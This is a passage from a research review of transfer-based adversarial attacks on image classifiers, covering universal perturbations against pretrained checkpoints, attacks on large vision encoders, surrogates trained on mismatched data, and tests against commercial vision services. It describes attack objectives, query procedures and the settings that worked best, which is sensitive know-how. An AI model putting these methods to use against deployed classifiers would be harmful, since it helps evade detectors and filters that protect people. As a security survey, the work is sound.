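Full fine-tuning changes the weights, so Ban and Dong looked for the part of the network that changes least. They compared fine-tuned models with their checkpoints and found that the early layers, which detect edges and textures, had moved less than the later ones. Their attack therefore makes the output of the first layer as large as possible:

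$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \lVert f_1(x+\delta) \rVert^2, \qquad -0.05 \le \delta_i \le 0.05 \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Here $\delta$ is the shared perturbation, $f_1$ is the first layer, and the average is over ImageNet images, whose labels the attack does not use. The budget of 0.05 is on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white. Very large responses in the first layer obscure the useful ones, and every later layer depends on the first layer's output. The attack also takes little compute, because the attacker needs to run only the first layer.

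Ban and Dong also optimised the perturbation on random noise with varying brightness and spread, because the owner's photographs may be brighter or have more contrast than ImageNet's. On one checkpoint this raised the average success rate from about 67% to 72%.

They tested the perturbations on ten classification tasks and three checkpoints. Two of the checkpoints, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-50, came from SimCLRv2, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph. The third, a ViT-B/16 transformer, came from MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table gives the percentage of test images that the fine-tuned classifier got wrong after the attack.

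| Checkpoint | Average over ten tasks | Lowest | Highest | Best earlier method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 72.20 | 11.40 (house numbers) | 94.99 (pets) | 59.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.80 | 45.09 (STL10, ten kinds of object) | 96.13 (cars) | 69.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.30 | 84.01 (birds) | 99.48 (aircraft) | 77.69 |

The averages include some cases where the attack nearly failed. Under attack, ResNet-101 misclassified only 11.4% of house numbers and 14.6% of CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-50 misclassified 95.29% of house numbers under the same method, so an attacker can't predict success from the task alone. These rates also include images that the classifier got wrong without any perturbation, so the attack caused even fewer errors on ResNet-101 than the two low rates suggest.

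Ban and Dong tested each perturbation after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 optimisation steps and reported the best result. An attacker without access to the target couldn't tell which version was best, so real success rates might be somewhat lower.

A perturbation that is very effective against a checkpoint may be less effective against models fine-tuned from it. One older method fooled a classifier built on the ResNet-101 checkpoint on 94.62% of ImageNet images, but averaged 59% on the ten fine-tuned tasks. The simplest version of the first-layer attack fooled the same ImageNet classifier on 37.44% of images, but averaged 67% on the fine-tuned tasks. An attacker who tunes an attack by its success rate on the checkpoint's original task could therefore end up with one that works less well on fine-tuned models.

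On STL10, one classifier became more vulnerable with longer fine-tuning. It classified 55.02% of perturbed images correctly after five rounds of training, but only 28.96% after 19 rounds, when it had converged. Over the same period, its accuracy on clean images rose by only 1.63 points. Stopping early would have left it much more resistant to the attack and only slightly less accurate, though this is one classifier on one task.

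The attack averaged 72% or more in its developers' tests but did worse in a later one. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* compared three versions of it with a new universal attack on six backbones pretrained on ImageNet, using classifiers for STL10. Ban and Dong's versions succeeded between 25% and 54% of the time, and the new attack between 53% and 62%. The later test used a smaller budget (10/255, or about 0.04), a smaller network, and CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet images to make the perturbations. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop, and researchers promoting a rival method ran the comparison.

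The attack in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* trains a small network to produce a single pattern that pushes features apart and changes the image's fine texture. According to the paper's plots, the attack still worked well after the owner had fully fine-tuned the backbone. When the attacker instead covered 3% of the image with a visible patch, success on STL10 rose to between 82% and 91%.

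### Classifiers built on large encoders

Most of these experiments used backbones that are small by current standards. Owners can now start from much larger ones, such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, or the DINO family, which was trained on images alone. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes such models as becoming the basis of many industrial applications. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) assumes an attacker who has downloaded the owner's encoder and whose adversarial examples still work after the owner fine-tunes it.

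One perturbation can disrupt several tasks at once. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the features of 18 encoders, including DINOv2, with a budget of 8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale and 50 PGD steps. They report that the attacks worked across tasks, model sizes and datasets, although an attack made for one known task damaged that task more. Silva and colleagues attacked the attention layers of CLIP and other transformers. These layers set how much each part of an image influences the others. This attack also disrupted multiple tasks, including classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation.

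Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, optimised one fixed pattern on UNI2-h, an encoder for microscope images of tissue. They tested it on a linear classifier that used the encoder's output to sort tissue into nine types. Adding the pattern to new images reduced accuracy to 12.27%, about what guessing among nine equally common types would give. The attacker did not need the classifier's weights, but the encoder's weights were frozen, as in last-layer tuning, and changing them might have weakened the attack.

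Attackers can also use an encoder to make a classifier give a particular wrong label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a network to alter each image so that its features match those of a chosen picture, such as a photograph of a dog. The owner's classifier should then give the altered image the same label as that picture, whatever that label is. Against CLIP, the attack succeeded 68% to 100% of the time across nine combinations of the attacker's images and the owner's task.

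The attack also succeeded at least 84% of the time on average against six small encoders that their owner had fully fine-tuned. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* does not make clear whether the attacker worked from the public weights or from the fine-tuned ones, which an outsider would not have. The study also gives no figure for its perturbation budget, so neither result shows what an attacker could achieve with a change too small to notice.

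### Holding a different checkpoint

All these savings depend on having the right checkpoint. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* gives some evidence of how much an attacker loses with a similar one. Its encoders all had the ResNet-18 architecture and were pretrained on CIFAR-10, but each used a different self-supervised method or a variant of one. The attacker made perturbations on one encoder and used them against classifiers built on others.

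The attack succeeded every time in all four cases where the attacker used the target's own encoder. With a different encoder, it succeeded 73% of the time on average over 32 pairs, with individual results from 3.61% to 99.87%. For instance, perturbations made on an encoder trained with SimCLR worked 99.87% of the time against one target and 19.59% against another.

This comparison comes close to separating the effect of a shared checkpoint from that of shared source data, because the architecture and pretraining data stay the same while the weights differ. Using the exact checkpoint clearly helped, but another checkpoint from the same data was often enough. The encoders were also trained with different methods, which may explain some of the drop in transfer. Attacks might transfer better between two encoders from separate runs of the same method.

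The pathology results are consistent with this. The pattern made on UNI2-h lowered accuracy from about 97% to 25.52% on the encoder Virchow2, and from about 96% to 48.69% on Prov-GigaPath. When Wang and colleagues randomly hid parts of the images and dropped some of the attention while making the pattern, it did less harm to the encoder they made it on and more to the others.

They then made patterns on several encoders in turn, switching every eight steps. As they added encoders, the patterns worked more evenly against encoders outside the pool, but did less damage to each encoder in it. An attacker who is unsure which public encoder the owner chose can therefore download several and make one pattern for all of them, but the attack will be weaker than one made on the right checkpoint alone.

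## Surrogates trained on data unlike the target's

Owners of black-box classifiers rarely publish their training images, so an attacker usually has to train the surrogate on other data. This data may be other images of the same kind, pictures of different things, or pictures in a different style. The less it resembles the target's data, the fewer features the two models are likely to share.

### Another sample of the same kind of image

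Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network also fooled others trained on a separate half of the data. Both halves came from the same collection, so the networks could learn the same patterns. Even a mismatch this mild can weaken an attack, though the effect varies by task. In the medical experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, it weakened attacks far more on tissue slides than on chest X-rays.

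To train a surrogate on data like the target's, the attacker needs a second labelled dataset similar to the owner's, and many targets are trained on tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by using the target's predictions as labels for the surrogate's training data.

### Letting the target label the images

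The attacker starts with a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit, and then repeats four steps:

1. Send the images to the target and record the label it gives each one.
2. Train the surrogate from random weights on the images and those labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for the target's label.
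4. Add the new images to the set.

In symbols, the set grows from one round to the next like this:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \Big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big) \;:\; x \in S_k \Big\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of images in round $k$, $O(x)$ is the label the target assigns to image $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the surrogate's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The new images are synthetic and lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which is where the attacker most needs the target's labels. Papernot and colleagues also tried sending the target random noise, but surrogates trained on it learned nothing useful.

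The attacker queries the target for labels instead of using a labelled dataset. These labels include the target's mistakes, so the surrogate learns to imitate the target rather than to do the task well.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier that MetaMind had trained for them on 50,000 handwritten digits and that returned only labels. They started one surrogate with 150 digits from the same public collection, though not from the target's training images, and another with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the two surrogates classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly. Yet the target misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the FGSM examples made on these surrogates, at $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a 0 to 1 scale. These rates include the roughly 5% of digits that the target got wrong anyway, and the perturbation is large, at about 77 of the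 255 steps between black and white.

The attack was about five and a half points less successful with the trackpad digits. Some of that drop may come from having 100 seeds instead of 150, so the effect of the mismatch itself could be smaller.

Starting with more seed images did not always improve transfer. Against a traffic sign classifier trained on 35,000 images, a surrogate that started from 500 photographs was less accurate than two that started from 1,000 (60.12% compared with 71.42%), but its adversarial examples transferred as well or better. Extra rounds of generating synthetic digits raised the success rate by only 3% to 9% at perturbation budgets up to 0.3, and slightly lowered it at larger ones. The step size, which sets how far each synthetic image is from its original, could matter more. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the success rate at $\epsilon = 0.25$ from 22.35% to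 10.82%.

The surrogate's training set doubles every round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds, and the target has to label them all. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a way to slow this growth, in which the attacker makes new versions of only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each round after the first few. Three ordinary rounds turn the 100 seeds into 800 images, and three more rounds that each add 400 bring the total to 2,000.

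None of this requires a pretrained checkpoint, but sending thousands of queries gives up much of the stealth of a transfer attack.

### Surrogates without the target's labels

Inkawhich and colleagues trained surrogates and targets with no classes in common. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "big cat", and gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the targets. They tested two splits. In one, the surrogates' and targets' classes both included some dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the other, which was harder, the surrogates were given all the dogs and the targets all the cats.

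Their attacks are targeted, which is a problem when the surrogate was not trained on the label the attacker wants. The attacker then needs a proxy, a class from the surrogate's training data whose images the target tends to give the wanted label. For instance, to make the target classify an image as "spider", the attacker can push the image towards the surrogate's "insect" class.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of pushing an image toward the proxy. An output attack raises the surrogate's final score for the proxy. A feature attack makes the responses in the surrogate's intermediate layers more like those for the proxy and less like those for the original image. Both attacks took ten steps with $\epsilon = 16/255$ on a 0 to 1 scale, used two or three surrogates at once, and perturbed only images that the target had classified correctly.

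They also used ready-made ImageNet classifiers as surrogates to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as campsites and bookshops. The table shows their results averaged over the pairs of wanted label and proxy they tried.

| Surrogate and target | Pairs | Feature attack: wanted label | Feature attack: any wrong label | Output attack: wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
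| ImageNet classes, more closely related | 11 | 32.5% | 63.5% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet classes, less closely related | 10 | 21.1% | 54.5% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet to Places365, label in both | 8 | 43.7% | 88.8% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet to Places365, label only in Places365 | 12 | 26.4% | 83.7% | 2.3% |

When the classes were less closely related, the feature attack's success rate fell by about a third for producing the wanted label, but by only about a seventh for producing any wrong label. An attacker who only wants the target to make a mistake can therefore tolerate a larger mismatch. The best pair's success at producing the wanted label also fell by about a third. With more closely related classes, a spaniel proxy made the targets answer with one of their two dog labels 69.2% of the time, while the best pair with less closely related classes reached 44.8%.

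Some proxies failed even though the target had seemed to confuse the two classes. When images were pushed towards "boat", the targets misclassified 59.9% of them but labelled only 2.1% "large vehicle". Inkawhich and colleagues tested only pairs that looked promising, so an attacker who wanted an arbitrary label would probably do worse than these averages.

The output attack did poorly in every row. It is designed to push inputs across the surrogate's decision boundaries, which have little relation to those of a target with different labels. The two models may still share features such as scales, fur or exoskeletons, which the feature attack acts on directly.

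Places365 classifiers made more errors under attack, even though Places365 differs more from ImageNet than one part of ImageNet does from another. Distance between datasets is therefore not the only thing that affects how well attacks transfer. One possible reason for the extra errors is that a smaller perturbation can fool a classifier with 365 labels, many for similar scenes, than one with 15 labels.

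Inkawhich and colleagues write that finding proxies takes few queries, but for Places365 they ran all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set through one target. An attacker could probably guess many of the pairs instead, such as a tent as the proxy for a campsite. The pattern of matches also hardly changed with the target's architecture, so the attacker could find it using a different model trained on similar data.

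A few hundred queries to the target can also strengthen an attack that the mismatch has weakened. With "monkey" as the proxy for the weasel family, the feature attack alone succeeded 24% of the time. When the attacker then adjusted each image using the target's outputs, the rate rose to 61% after 500 queries and 81% after 1,000. Without the surrogate, the same query method succeeded 12% of the time after 500 queries and 30% after 1,000.

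### Other domains and the choice of augmentation

In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) allowed the attacker no queries and no training images from the target's domain. They trained one ResNet-50 backbone on ImageNet and used it against classifiers for comic books, flowers, birds and food. They trained all 16 targets from random weights, so surrogate and target shared neither pretraining nor task data.

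The backbone learned without labels from altered copies of pictures, much as the SimCLRv2 checkpoints did. The attack then pushes its features away from those of the original image by making this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_{l} \frac{\lVert h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_l(x) \rVert_2} \;-\; \cos\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $h$ is the backbone's final output, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Each fraction measures how far a layer's features have moved relative to their original size. If a layer's features were (3, 4), which have length 5, and become (3, −1), they have moved by 5 and the fraction is 1. The attack also randomly crops and resizes the image at each step and smooths the perturbation, so that it depends less on fine details of the surrogate.

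The budget was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the same as in the tests by Inkawhich and colleagues and about six times the budget in the medical study. Li and colleagues also ran the attack with two other surrogates, an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a backbone trained without labels in the standard way. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four target architectures.

| Target's task | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Unlabelled training, standard | Unlabelled training, modified |
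|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 66.6 | 26.1 | 83.8 |
| Flowers | 11.3 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Birds | 64.8 | 17.8 | 81.6 |
| Food | 79.5 | 40.9 | 94.2 |

Li and colleagues do not say whether these rates exclude images the target had already misclassified, but rates as low as 6.7% mean there can be few such images.

The last two columns differ in how the ImageNet pictures were processed for the backbone's training. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped, flipped or blurred ones. Li and colleagues dropped the alterations that affect colour, such as turning pictures grey, and added a filter that removed fine detail. Success on comic books rose from 26.1% to 83.8%. They believe standard augmentation leaves the backbone with the wrong balance between shape and texture, but they changed the augmentation and the filter together, so the results don't show how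 much each contributed.

Augmentation that suits one use of a backbone may make it a poor surrogate. The standard backbone did worse than the ordinary classifier on all four tasks, so an attacker can't assume that pretraining without labels produces features that transfer more widely.

The crafting method also made a large difference. A common momentum-based attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 classifier had an average success rate of 35.2% on comic books and 18.3% on birds. The attack by Li and colleagues, with an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, averaged 66.6% on comic books and 64.8% on birds. But the common attack did slightly better on flowers, at 16.8% compared with 11.3%. So a low success rate across domains may come from the crafting method as much as from the data.

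An attacker who has a few images from the target's domain can train a surrogate on them by making it rebuild the images from rotated or jigsaw-shuffled copies. Li and colleagues describe this earlier attack but left it out of their comparison because it needs such data.

### Different search engines and class balances

When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) were trying to test the classifiers of large technology companies, they had no idea what data to train a surrogate on. This led them to build DUMB, the benchmark presented in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. It varies three things an attacker may get wrong: the source of the dataset, the model architecture, and the balance between classes.

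One study collected photographs from both Bing and Google for three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). For each task and search engine, it trained classifiers at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, discarding images of one class to set the balance. It used three architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, which gave 72 classifiers, 24 per task. Each classifier served as the surrogate for seven attacks on every classifier for the same task, including itself.

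The architecture mattered most, and the attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same one, even if their training images came from different search engines. On the task of telling men from women, the strongest attack fooled the target almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions. When the architectures differed, the attacks often barely worked.

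All these classifiers were fine-tuned versions of standard networks, so two with the same architecture probably started from the same public checkpoint. Alecci and colleagues did not separate the effects of architecture and checkpoint, so their architecture effect may partly be a checkpoint effect. If so, sharing a checkpoint with the target helped the attacker more than using images from the same search engine.

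But this is an easy test of whether attacks transfer between models trained on different data. Both search engines returned ordinary photographs of the same two classes, and Alecci and colleagues removed unsuitable pictures from both sets by hand. They removed duplicates within each set, but the same photograph could still have appeared in both.

Their separate analysis of data source does not measure how much a mismatch weakens attacks either. It compares Bing surrogates attacking Google targets with Google surrogates attacking Bing targets, so every surrogate is mismatched with its target. Attacks on Google-trained targets worked better for both men and women, and those targets were also less accurate. Measuring the effect of a mismatch would also require surrogates trained on the target's own source.

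Class imbalance made the rarer class easier to attack and the more common class harder. If four fifths of the training images are dogs, the classifier tends to label ambiguous images as dogs, so an attacker can easily make a cat pass as a dog but has trouble doing the reverse. With targets trained on a 20/80 split, attacks on the rarer class worked regardless of the surrogate's class balance. This could favour real attackers, who want malware or hate speech to pass as harmless files or posts, which are usually more common.

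Alecci and colleagues allowed large perturbations, with $\epsilon$ as high as 0.3. They tuned each attack to fool the surrogate as often as possible while keeping a standard score of similarity to the original image at 0.4 or above, where 1 means identical. They also tried six simple changes that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. These changes beat the gradient-based attacks in 79 to 101 of the 336 comparisons per task, mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. An attacker with a badly matched surrogate may therefore gain little over simple image edits.

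### Different images are not different training data

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, extended this benchmark and DUMBer, a 2025 successor that added defended classifiers, to deepfake detection. They trained five detectors from scratch on the FaceForensics++ dataset and perturbed images from that dataset or from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. The table gives success rates, on a 0 to 1 scale, for PGD with a budget of 9/255.

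| Images perturbed | The target's own gradient | Another detector as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | 65.1% | 66.7% |

Every surrogate and every target in the study was trained on FaceForensics++, and only the images under attack changed. The study therefore does not show that attacks work when the surrogate's training data differs from the target's. Serrano and colleagues nevertheless label the lower row "cross-dataset" and conclude that attackers do not need the owner's data, and Mamede and colleagues summarise the study as evidence that attacks survive a dataset mismatch.

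The drop has another cause. In the left column, the attacker uses the target's own gradient and has no mismatch to overcome, yet the success rate still fell to 65.1%. The detectors also performed worse on Celeb-DF-V2 images before any attack, with an average AUC of 0.798 compared with 0.954. The success rates count every misclassified image, so some of the apparent successes on Celeb-DF-V2 are images the detectors would have misclassified without an attack.

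The experiments on mismatched data change different things, so their results answer different questions:

| Experiment | Surrogate's training data | Images perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, digits | A few seeds and synthetic copies, labelled by the target | The target's kind of image |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Different classes | The target's classes |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | The target's domain |
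| Alecci and colleagues, different sources | The other search engine | From the surrogate's search engine |
| Serrano and colleagues, Celeb-DF-V2 | The same as the target's | A different deepfake dataset |

When Alecci and colleagues switched search engines, they changed both the surrogate's training data and the images they perturbed, so any drop in attack success could come from either change.

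### When broad pretraining makes up for mismatched data

The results on birds, food and comic books show that a surrogate trained only on ImageNet can fool targets that had no ImageNet pretraining and learned from entirely different images. Shared pretraining therefore isn't always necessary. The medical comparisons don't necessarily contradict this. In those, pretrained surrogates did worse than randomly initialised ones against targets trained from scratch, but the randomly initialised surrogates had learned from the target's own images. Li and colleagues did not test such a surrogate, and it might have beaten theirs. Their larger budget may also have made up for a poor match between the models.

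Similarity to ImageNet can't explain the results on its own. The attack worked about equally well on birds, of which ImageNet has many kinds, and on comic books, which look quite unlike its photographs. Flowers were by far the hardest, even though the flower images are ordinary photographs.

The flower classifiers may have been hard to fool, which would fit the medical results for networks trained from scratch on few images. Their dataset has only 40 to 258 images per class, and far fewer in total than the other three datasets. An owner with so few images would more likely fine-tune a public checkpoint. Fine-tuning made the flower classifier in Zhang and colleagues' white-box tests far more fragile. The 27.8% that Li and colleagues report may therefore understate the risk to a typical owner with a small dataset.

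The attacks on scene classifiers show that broad pretraining helps less when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. To get even this smaller benefit, the attacker has to use the checkpoint's features instead of its output.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from pretraining and how much from seeing a large variety of images. For a surrogate trained only on ImageNet, the two are the same. An experiment could separate them by training surrogates on datasets that differ from the target's to varying degrees, with one copy of each starting from an ImageNet checkpoint and another from random weights. If the pretrained copies' advantage in transfer grew as the datasets became less similar to the target's, that would suggest pretraining compensates for the mismatch. The targets would also need to be trained from both kinds of starting weights, as in the medical comparisons.

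## Whether laboratory results hold against commercial services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the target themselves, so they knew how its starting weights and training images compared with the surrogate's. Someone who attacks a commercial image recognition service usually knows neither. Mao and colleagues tested this situation on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They varied both the surrogate's pretraining and its dataset, and sent each service only finished adversarial images. Papernot and colleagues had reported much higher success rates against models hosted by Amazon and Google, but they had trained their surrogates on the targets' outputs.

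### Eighteen surrogates for each task

Mao and colleagues trained the object surrogates on ten ImageNet classes and the gender surrogates on Adience, a public collection of faces. For each task, they trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, starting from either weights pretrained on ImageNet or random weights. They used three versions of each dataset: raw, augmented, and adversarial (with adversarial versions of the images added).

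This makes 18 ResNets per task. Nine attacks on each give 162 of the study's 180 settings, and the other 18 presumably come from VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Every setting used the same 200 images, for a total of 36,000 adversarial examples. The gender task had only three targets because Google does not offer gender classification.

FGSM, PGD and several of their variants could change each pixel by up to 0.1, presumably on a 0 to 1 scale, which is about 26 of the 255 steps between black and white. This limit is about ten times the one in the medical study, and the researchers could see mild noise in some of the images. Three of the other attacks, including one by Carlini and Wagner, search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so they usually alter the image much less.

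### Scoring a service that returns many labels

It is hard to tell whether an attack on a commercial service has succeeded, because the service returns several labels, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but a scorer who checked only the top label would count an error. The service may also use a broader or narrower word than the surrogate, such as "gun" where the surrogate has "weapon".

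Mao and colleagues dealt with this by listing the labels from each service that they would accept as equivalent to each surrogate class. They built the lists by hand from the services' responses to the original photographs. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS. For Aliyun and Baidu they set the threshold at 10%, because these services give low scores to many of their labels.

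If $P$ is the service's response, made up of labels $l$ with scores $s$, $M_c$ is the list of accepted labels for class $c$, and $\sigma$ is the threshold, the two measures for objects are:

$$\text{misclassified} \iff \text{no } (l,s) \in P \text{ has } l \in M_{c_o} \text{ and } s > \sigma$$

$$\text{matched} \iff \text{some } (l,s) \in P \text{ has } l \in M_{c_t} \text{ and } s > \sigma$$

Here $c_o$ is the original class and $c_t$ is the wrong class the surrogate gives the altered image. Suppose an attack makes the surrogate classify a keyboard as a baseball, and the service returns both "computer keyboard" and "baseball" with scores above the threshold. The example is matched because the surrogate's wrong label appears, but it is not misclassified because the right label appears too.

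The scores depend on how broad the lists are. One of the lists for "engine" includes "car" and "van", which makes misclassification look rarer and matching look more common than a narrower list would. Mao and colleagues therefore warn readers not to rank the services by these results. Comparisons between surrogates are safer, because every surrogate was scored with the same lists and thresholds.

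Both rates also count every example sent, including any photograph that the service would have got wrong or matched without an attack. The study's finding that the matching rates are significantly above zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate without an attack may also have been above zero.

### How much pretraining and the dataset mattered

The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over all the ResNet settings. An attacker who picked a setting at random could expect about these rates.

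| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Mao and colleagues used linear regression to estimate the average change in the success rate when one choice changes and the others stay the same. The next table gives these changes in percentage points. The first row compares pretrained surrogates with randomly initialised ones, the next two compare each altered dataset with the raw one, and the last compares FGSM with a universal perturbation.

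| Choice | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −1.8 (p < 0.01) | +2.0 (p < 0.01) | +1.9 (p < 0.01) | +1.3 (p < 0.01) |
| Augmented dataset | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 (p < 0.1) | +0.8 (p < 0.1) | +1.0 (p < 0.1) |
| Adversarial dataset | +1.0 (p < 0.1) | +0.7 (p < 0.05) | −2.1 (p < 0.01) | −1.6 (p < 0.01) |
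| FGSM | +7.3 (p < 0.01) | +2.1 (p < 0.01) | +9.2 (p < 0.01) | +7.0 (p < 0.01) |

Pretraining changed the average success rate by at most about two percentage points. In the object task, it made the services slightly less likely to miss the right label and slightly more likely to return the same wrong label as the surrogate. One version of the regression gives a fall of 4.8 points in object misclassification instead of 1.8, but the larger figure is probably a mistake. That version differs only in including the surrogate's depth, which should not affect the estimate when every depth appears equally often with every other choice.

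Mao and colleagues write that neither augmentation nor adversarial training was strongly correlated with attack success. That fits the results for the object task, but in the gender task, training on adversarial images lowered attack success by about as much as pretraining raised it.

Some choices also had different effects when combined. With an 18-layer ResNet, pretraining and augmentation together raised the rate at which services labelled men as women by 5.4 points, and half of that increase appeared only when the attacker used both. In the object task, the same combination lowered the misclassification rate by 1.4 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that these interactions are chaotic, and that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

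The p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. The regression for objects treats 648 results as independent, but they come from only 18 surrogates, nine of them pretrained. If those nine happened to be slightly worse for attacks than other pretrained surrogates, all 324 of their results would be affected.

The regression also estimates a single pretraining effect for all the services, so pretraining could have helped against one service and hurt against another without this showing in the average.

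The service and the attack algorithm mattered far more than pretraining and the surrogate dataset. In a regression, the service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in object misclassification. Adding pretraining and the dataset explained another 1.1%, and adding the attack algorithm explained another 24.3%. For the other three measures, pretraining and the dataset together explained between 4.3% and 6.8%.

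These small effects are consistent with the large ones in the medical and deepfake experiments, where researchers compared targets whose pretraining they knew. Under the compatibility view, an ImageNet surrogate would have little advantage if the services' classifiers had little in common with an ImageNet checkpoint.

### Two tasks with different tuning

Mao and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped more with gender classification because it is the simpler task. On a complex task, they reason, training can reach many solutions that work about equally well. Pretraining may then lead the surrogate to a solution whose decision boundaries differ from the service's, which would weaken untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks might suffer less because they depend more on the direction towards the target class, which accurate models should share. They did not test this explanation.

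A simpler difference between the tasks is that Mao and colleagues tuned only the last layer of the pretrained surrogates for object classification, but all the weights of those for gender classification. The tasks also differ in the number of classes, image size, the number of training images, and whether the checkpoint's pretraining data included the surrogate dataset.

Any of these could explain why pretraining affected the tasks differently. The tuning mode is a plausible explanation, because Arakelyan and colleagues found that a mismatch in tuning weakened attacks more than any other gap they tested in the attacker's knowledge. But it would not obviously explain why the object surrogates got worse at causing errors and better at producing a particular label. Running both kinds of tuning on both tasks would show how much of the difference is due to the tuning mode.

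### What well-chosen settings achieved

The average rates are poor for an attacker, but Mao and colleagues argue that attackers can do consistently better by choosing their settings well. They mainly recommend FGSM, which misled the services about 12 percentage points more often than the Carlini and Wagner attack did in the object task.

The surrogate's architecture mattered too, though no architecture family was best throughout. In a separate test with pretrained VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version raised object misclassification by 7.8 points over the 11-layer one, while the 13- and 19-layer versions made almost no difference, so an attacker could not have picked the best version from the number of layers.

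Adding up the estimates from that test gives an expected misclassification rate for a pretrained VGG-16 with FGSM. The table compares these rates with the averages and the results of a random-noise attack, all in per cent.

| Service | Average ResNet setting | Pretrained VGG-16 with FGSM, estimated | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 42.4 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 29.0 | 16.5 |
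| Aliyun | 6.4 | 30.4 | 25.4 |

In the noise attack, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The attack did not use the surrogate's gradient, but it still did much better than the average setting on all four services. On three of them, it came within about six points of the estimate for the best VGG surrogate.

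Much of the success against these services may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than from weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share. Misclassification was strongly correlated (above 0.8) with the length of the perturbation, but only weakly with the largest change to any one pixel. FGSM produces long perturbations because it moves almost every value by the full budget, which gives a length of about 89 for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Moving only a tenth of the values by the same amount would give a length of 28.

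The study did not measure how often the services fail on random noise that was not first tested on a surrogate, so it is hard to tell how much the surrogate contributed, or how much its pretraining could have. Shuffled perturbations did almost no harm in the medical experiments, but they were about a tenth the size of those used against the services.

Newer attacks might transfer better from the same surrogate. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that Mao and colleagues tested only attacks published before 2017. Zhao and Zhang's team compared 23 attacks on ImageNet, and their targets included Google Cloud Vision. Some of these attacks alter the image at each step. The earliest of them, which randomly resizes and pads the image, beat all the later ones when each used the same number of altered copies. Nearly all transfer attacks also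 damaged the image's appearance more than PGD did at the same perturbation budget, so a higher success rate may come with changes that people are more likely to notice.

Mao and colleagues conclude that companies should take transfer attacks seriously because even an inexperienced attacker can sometimes succeed with little effort. This holds for an attacker who can send many images and accept that most will fail. But their results give little support to the idea that the attack is easy because of pretraining.

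### Whether one example will fool one target

An attacker who has only one attempt needs to predict whether a particular image will transfer. Mao and colleagues found two predictors that an attacker can check on the surrogate without contacting the service. Images that the surrogate misclassified before any attack transferred at least as well as other images, and often much better, although those images may have been hard for the services to classify too. Adversarial examples also transferred more often when the surrogate gave the wrong label a much higher probability than the next most likely one.

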